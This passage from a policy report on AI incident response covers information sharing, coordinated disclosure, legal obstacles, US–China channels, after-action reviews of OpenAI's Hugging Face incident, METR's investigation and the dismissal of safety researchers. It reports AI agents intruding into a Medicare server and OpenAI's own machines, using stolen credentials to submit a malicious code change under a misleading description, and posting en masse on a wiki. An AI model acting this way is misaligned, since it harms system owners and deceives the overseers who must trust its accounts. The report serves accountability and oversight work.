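- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum keeps the scope of information sharing narrow so that the specialists who receive the information can use it. This is sensible, since a busy engineer will soon ignore a channel full of general news. But the Irregular problem fits the list poorly, because an open internet connection at a contractor is not a weakness in a model, and no outsider was trying to steal a model. A member could describe the incidents as evidence of hacking ability, but the other members most needed to know that the connection was open.

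Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, including research, testing, monitoring and improving their incident response plans. Warning a victim is not one of them. Suppose Anthropic tells Google through the Forum that a contractor's logs contain a small firm's passwords. Google's lawyers could reasonably ask whether the agreement lets Google warn the firm. The Forum should add a tenth purpose, warning people at risk.

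The Forum's distinction between sharing, reporting and response helps keep a confidential exchange between engineers from becoming a legal filing. However, an urgent warning to a competitor does not fit neatly into either sharing or response. The Forum sees sharing as a continuing exchange, while a warning concerns a particular incident and may need action within hours. But the Forum's outline of response mentions only internal teams, affected parties and outside help such as lawyers, contractors and government agencies.

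In May 2026, before the disclosures began, the Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gave no examples or numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not mention the Forum in their public accounts of the Irregular cases. They describe a warning that went from Anthropic to Irregular and then to OpenAI, though members may also have used the Forum privately. Any such exchange would have excluded contractors, xAI and Chinese developers, although the Forum plans to admit more companies and explore sharing with governments.

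### Sharing centres and coordinated disclosure

In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry share information about attacks through a common centre. These centres date from the late 1990s, when the American government encouraged each critical industry to set one up. Banks have one, as do hospitals and electricity companies. A member sends in details of an attack, analysts remove the member's name, and the centre alerts the other members. Staff at the larger centres are on duty day and night.

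Many centres label each message with a colour to show who may see it. Recipients must keep a red message to themselves. They may share an amber one with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a green one with others in their field. Anyone may publish a message marked clear. Anthropic could have sent an amber warning on 24 July without negotiating what each recipient was allowed to do with it.

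The centres depend on members who contribute as well as read. A free American government system for exchanging technical signs of attacks distributed 93 per cent fewer of them in 2022 than in 2020, mainly because one important agency stopped contributing, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The Forum has only six members, so it could lose much of its value if one of them stopped contributing. It could publish how many warnings each member sends every year without revealing their contents.

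Coordinated vulnerability disclosure deals with a single flaw. The person who finds it tells the maker privately, and both disclose it publicly once a patch is ready. If the flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can bring the companies together. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates web names into numerical addresses. Engineers from the affected companies met secretly at Microsoft in March, and the companies released their patches on the same day in July. Full details leaked about two weeks later, after many users had had a chance to install the patches.

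Secrecy worked less well for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that researchers reported to manufacturers in 2017. The companies kept the flaws secret for about seven months, and Intel did not tell the US government's cybersecurity team before the news broke. Smaller companies that had not been told could only start their repairs once the flaws were public.

Developers could have agreed on a common publication date after the Irregular incidents. A two-week limit from Anthropic's discovery would have expired on 7 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all made statements by then, so only Google would have had to speak sooner. Irregular could then have published one complete account, instead of letting the public piece it together over seven weeks.

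A software maker can fix a flaw by releasing a new version, but an AI developer can't release a fix for its competitors' models. If those models also attack real websites when they get stuck, each competitor has to retrain or restrict its own, so it needs the details early.

### Competition law, trade secrets and lawsuits

Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate on matters such as prices, output or which suppliers to use, so lawyers get nervous when competitors exchange information. The risk in a technical warning is small. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so a legal lead should check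 that it is in force before relying on it.

The antitrust risk comes from what companies agree to do after the warning. If four developers jointly decided to stop hiring Irregular, it could complain of a boycott. If they agreed to delay their next models, customers could complain that they had restricted competition. Each company should therefore receive the facts and decide alone how to respond. Calls between companies should follow a written agenda, with a lawyer present when time allows, and should not touch on prices, customers or release dates.

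Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle because a transcript can reveal a lot about an unreleased model, but most warnings don't need to include a transcript. The name of the software, the open connection and the dates to search are enough for a first check. If another company needs more, an independent investigator can read the transcript and answer its questions. Irregular also wants companies to agree on how to share transcripts before the next incident, so they don't have to negotiate over secrets while an agent is still active.

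A company that sends a warning worries that a plaintiff will use it as an admission of fault, and the company that receives it worries that ignoring it will look negligent. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer not to receive warnings at all. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share or receive technical signs of an attack in the approved way, and receiving one does not create a duty to act. The protection clearly covers server addresses and malicious files, but probably not a warning that a model cheats when it gets stuck, so Congress would have to extend it to cover AI behaviour.

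The Forum adds that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator, since companies would then share less. That is fair, but it should not exempt the incident itself from reporting. A developer whose agent has broken into a hospital should have to report the break-in, whether or not it has also told its competitors. Otherwise, companies could tell each other about incidents through a private exchange while keeping them from regulators.

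Even with these remedies, companies will have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because a warning spares their rivals an embarrassment they have already suffered themselves. The best answer is for companies to warn each other, since the one giving a warning now may need the next one. A developer can also require the testing firms it hires to join a sharing system, because those firms work for several rivals and are often the first to see a shared fault.

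### Governments and the US–China channel

Unlike an industry association, governments can verify a victim's identity, protect companies that share information, and reach developers that are not members. They can also cause incidents by running tests, as the British exercise showed. After that exercise, OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other developers to agree on safer practices.

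*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assessed 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information up to the end of August, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. Contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which suggests some interest among Chinese companies in the joint response the report recommends.

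On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence. China's State Council confirmed the plan the next day but used "AI" instead of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November.

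Neither the US nor China gave many details. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel through which each country could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen that month, President Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but did not explain them, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

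The channel would be most useful when a country cannot tell who is attacking it. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A message within hours could explain that the intrusion came from a company's test and that the company had stopped the agent.

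The other government might not believe this, since a spy agency could use the same excuse. The warning should therefore include facts the recipient can check, such as the addresses the agent used, when it was active and when it stopped. It should leave out the details of any unrepaired flaw, because either government might be tempted to exploit them. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within two days, and American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use.

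A channel also needs people who will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine test messages, perhaps once a month, would be an easy way to start, and each side could record how long the other takes to reply.

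A developer can use a government channel only through its own government, so it should know whom to call there and what that person will need. It should also keep direct security contacts at the main Chinese developers and cloud companies, because a compromised server is easier to isolate if an engineer can reach its owner without waiting for two governments to agree on a message.

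## Reviewing the response and admitting outside investigators

After containing an incident, a developer still has to investigate why the AI system misbehaved, in a root-cause report, and how the company responded, in an after-action review. For the Medicare intrusion, the root-cause report would cover why a model looking for a statistic ran commands on a government server. The after-action review would cover why OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, a problem that retraining the model would not fix.

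The US Army developed after-action reviews in the 1970s to help units learn from training. Soldiers of all ranks compare what they planned with what happened and discuss why the two differed. An AI developer can hold a first session within a week, before people forget what they knew at each point, and finish the review within about two months. Someone who took no part in the response should lead the review. Victims should contribute too, because only they know whether the notices they received made sense.

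### What OpenAI and Anthropic examined

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* devotes fewer than three of its 37 pages to the company's initial response. The table compares that account with the questions an after-action review should answer.

| Function | What a review should ask | What OpenAI's account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | When did the legal hold go out, and what had staff already lost? | Some of the items that responders saved |
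| Reporting to authorities | When did each reporting clock start, and what did the first report omit? | No mention of regulators |
| Notifying those affected | How long did each victim wait once the developer had evidence, and could they act on the notice? | The date for Hugging Face, but not for the Modal customer or the owners of leaked credentials |
| Helping those affected | What did victims ask for, and what did they have to pay for themselves? | A statement that OpenAI collaborated with them |
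| Informing the public | What did staff know when each statement went out that it left out? | A mention of the public updates, with no assessment of them |
| Coordinating with other developers | Who else ran the same software, and when did they hear? | Joint work on repairs with the software's maker, but no mention of other developers |

The gaps are partly deliberate. OpenAI writes that the report focuses on technical lessons and that the company is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Publishing the technical findings first was reasonable, but OpenAI gave no date for finishing that review and did not promise to publish it.

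OpenAI is more candid in the report about the warnings that came before the break-in, which are the main subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But it does not explain why on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and including none of the employees'. The employees' reasoning matters more for an after-action review because it affects what OpenAI should fix. If staff thought the alert was routine, they need better training, but if they feared the consequences of stopping a test, managers need to change the rules.

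Anthropic's account of its three break-ins, published on 30 July, covers more of the response, from the search of old test runs to the attempts to reach victims. But Anthropic had contacted those victims three days earlier, which was too soon to know whether its help had worked. It could have asked them a few months later and published a follow-up.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the terms of its investigation, so the procedure is unusually well documented. Three people did the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They visited OpenAI three times:

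1. From the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, they studied about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.
2. On 5 and 6 August, they returned to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and to run more experiments.
3. On 15 and 16 August, they received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for use of the agents' main message board.

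METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

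OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which is probably why Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed, a question OpenAI proposed.

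OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication, except the general terms of the investigation. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 of them publicly, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR stated at the front of its report that, apart from the cuts it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a cut is trivial or serious.

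### Whether the terms were too narrow

US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) expressed "serious alarm" about the investigation and other matters in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data covering only one week. He asked whether the company had refused any of METR's requests and whether the investigators had seen all the instructions given to the agents.

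The period did not cover the first message boards in May or the agents' takeover of machines on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The seven questions also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. That omission looked worse by early September, because researchers had found the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents had written on a German wiki. OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope, so METR could not assess how well the company had responded.

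A second criticism is that investigators are less independent when they need the company's permission to return, because they have a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern had affected some of its judgements about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check how much the concern changed the report's tone.

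METR also described weaknesses in its own method. The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of the AI lying to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Checking a sample with another developer's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have objected to giving a competitor's model its transcripts.

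In OpenAI's favour, it supplied more data each time METR found a gap, and only 28 days passed between the agreement and the published report. The terms were reasonable for a quick study of what the agents did and why, but too narrow for the only outside investigation whose findings the public could read.

METR had proposed something more ambitious the day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants developers to log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it. The researchers would be able to:

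- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents
- for the most thorough investigations, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's agreement with METR fits that description. But these proposals focus on the model, so even a full investigation of this kind might not explain why a victim waited a month to be notified.

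### Accident investigation boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an American air crash without being invited. It can demand records and testimony, and companies cannot edit its findings. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its independence from government has limits, since President Trump dismissed one member in 2025.

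Airlines and manufacturers help the NTSB establish the facts, because they know their own machines, but they do not take part in its analysis. Their lawyers and insurers cannot join the investigation. The NTSB also controls what participants may disclose. In 2024, after Boeing staff discussed an open investigation with journalists, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from that investigation. OpenAI, by contrast, decided what the people investigating it could publish.

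The NTSB also examines the response to an accident, which can reveal failures that an investigation of the cause alone would miss. In February 2023, an overheated wheel bearing derailed a freight train carrying toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, officials burned off the contents of five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The NTSB found that the burn had been unnecessary, and that the railway, Norfolk Southern, and its contractors had given the official in charge incomplete and misleading information. It also found that the railway's delay in telling emergency crews what the train was carrying had put the crews and the public in greater danger.

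Under federal law, nobody can use the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still use the facts its staff collect to make their case. Companies therefore have less to fear from a frank analysis. A private investigation like METR's has no such protection, which gives a cautious legal lead a reason to keep its scope narrow.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a weaker version of the same idea. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, with members from government and private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some members worked for competitors of the companies it might review. Even so, its last report, published in April 2024, was severe. It examined how Chinese hackers had broken into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service, and it called the intrusion preventable.

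The board also criticised how Microsoft communicated. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial key. It later realised that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board recommended better ways to notify and support victims. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

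A board with the NTSB's powers would suit serious AI incidents better than one that depends on goodwill. It would have to work faster, because the NTSB often takes a year or more and a developer may have replaced the model by then. The NTSB publishes a preliminary report on the facts of a major accident after about a month, and an AI board could do the same. Until one exists, a developer can agree better terms with an outside investigator before it has an incident:

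- The investigators choose the period and can follow the evidence beyond it.
- They examine the response as well as the model, and interview staff without a manager present.
- They can run the model in a sealed environment. If the company refuses, they can publish its reason.
- The company can remove trade secrets, private data and details of unrepaired flaws, but has to mark every cut. A neutral person chosen in advance settles disputes.

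### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's contact and that Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

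OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

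Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They believe Korbak followed the policies as they stood.

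The other two cases have less to do with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without violating someone's privacy, and people who have lost their jobs have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true if he shared something that OpenAI considered secret but he considered part of his job. It would be much easier to tell whether he broke a rule if there were a written one from July.

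The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations and said it has not abandoned its safety commitment. Whether or not the allegations are true, the next employee who deals with an outside investigator may send every question to a lawyer first.

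Companies do need limits. An employee could reveal how to build a model, pass on a victim's passwords or describe a flaw that nobody has repaired. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people within the company, but it probably does not cover conversations with a private evaluator. The developer therefore has to write its own rules, and staff need them before the investigators arrive:

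> You may answer these investigators' questions about the incident, including questions about your managers' decisions. You do not need permission, and no manager will attend. You may show them any record on the attached list. For anything else, ask [name], who will reply within four hours and, if the answer is no, tell the investigators why. Use only the shared folder and the agreed chat channel. If you share something by mistake, tell [name] the same day, and we will not punish you for it. These rules do not limit your right to speak to a regulator or the police.

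For a year after the investigation, the board's safety committee should also approve any dismissal of someone who worked with the investigators. This would let someone outside management confirm that the reason was genuine, while still allowing the company to dismiss an employee who had sold secrets. Investigators can tell that staff are afraid to talk when every answer comes through the legal department or several people use the same careful wording.

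### Turning promises into checks

A review achieves little if nobody carries out its recommendations. The NTSB keeps a public record of each recommendation, including the recipient's replies and whether the NTSB considers the recipient's action acceptable. A developer can keep a similar list of its own promises. Each promise needs an owner with enough authority to carry it out, a date, and a check that people outside the company can see.

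The table does this for four promises that OpenAI made in August and September 2026. The owners, dates and checks are suggestions.

| Promise | Owner | Check and date |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules on who decides what in misalignment incidents, including notices to victims | Head of safety | By 31 January 2027, an auditor asks five on-call staff who can approve a notice, and publishes how many know |
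| Pausing an activity if responders cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Head of security | Every quarter, OpenAI publishes the number of severe alerts and how many responders handled on time |
| Improvements from the review of how OpenAI responds to alignment incidents | Chief executive | By 28 February 2027, OpenAI publishes the review, with comments from victims who wish to add them |
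| Ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators | Head of research | Every quarter, the evaluators publish what they asked for and did not receive |

Altman made the last promise publicly on 12 September, according to Korbak and colleagues. The evaluators should check whether this one was kept, because OpenAI could honestly believe it had given them enough access while they were still waiting for an important record.

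A promise should stay on the list until it passes the check, even if its owner says the work is done. If the company misses a deadline, it should publish the reason and a new deadline. A promise whose deadline keeps moving, or whose owner has left without a replacement, is probably at risk of not being kept.

OpenAI's promised disclosure framework shows why the date matters. When the company confirmed the German wiki incident in early September, it said only that the framework would appear "in the coming weeks", as Constantin reported. The closest match is the section headed "Incident Response and Disclosure" in OpenAI's statement of 18 November, about ten and a half weeks later. OpenAI should say whether it regards that section as the framework and, if not, announce a date.

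A framework could also appear on time and change nothing. One test is to apply it to past incidents. According to Blumenthal, the researchers who found the wiki posts believe that OpenAI knew about them by June and took steps to cut off access. Under a useful framework, OpenAI would have told the site's owner that month and the public soon afterwards. A framework that would have let OpenAI keep quiet about the posts until September is too weak.

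A promise that others could check would read:

> By 16 October, [name] will publish our rules on which incidents we disclose, to whom and how quickly. The rules will cover unwanted posts and failed break-ins as well as serious harm. By 31 January, [auditor] will choose 20 incidents at random from our full register and report publicly how often we followed the rules. If we miss either date, [name] will explain why on this page the same day.

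The auditor has to choose incidents from the full register, because a sample of those OpenAI had disclosed could not reveal any it had withheld. The outside auditors that OpenAI has promised the White House it will hire could do this.
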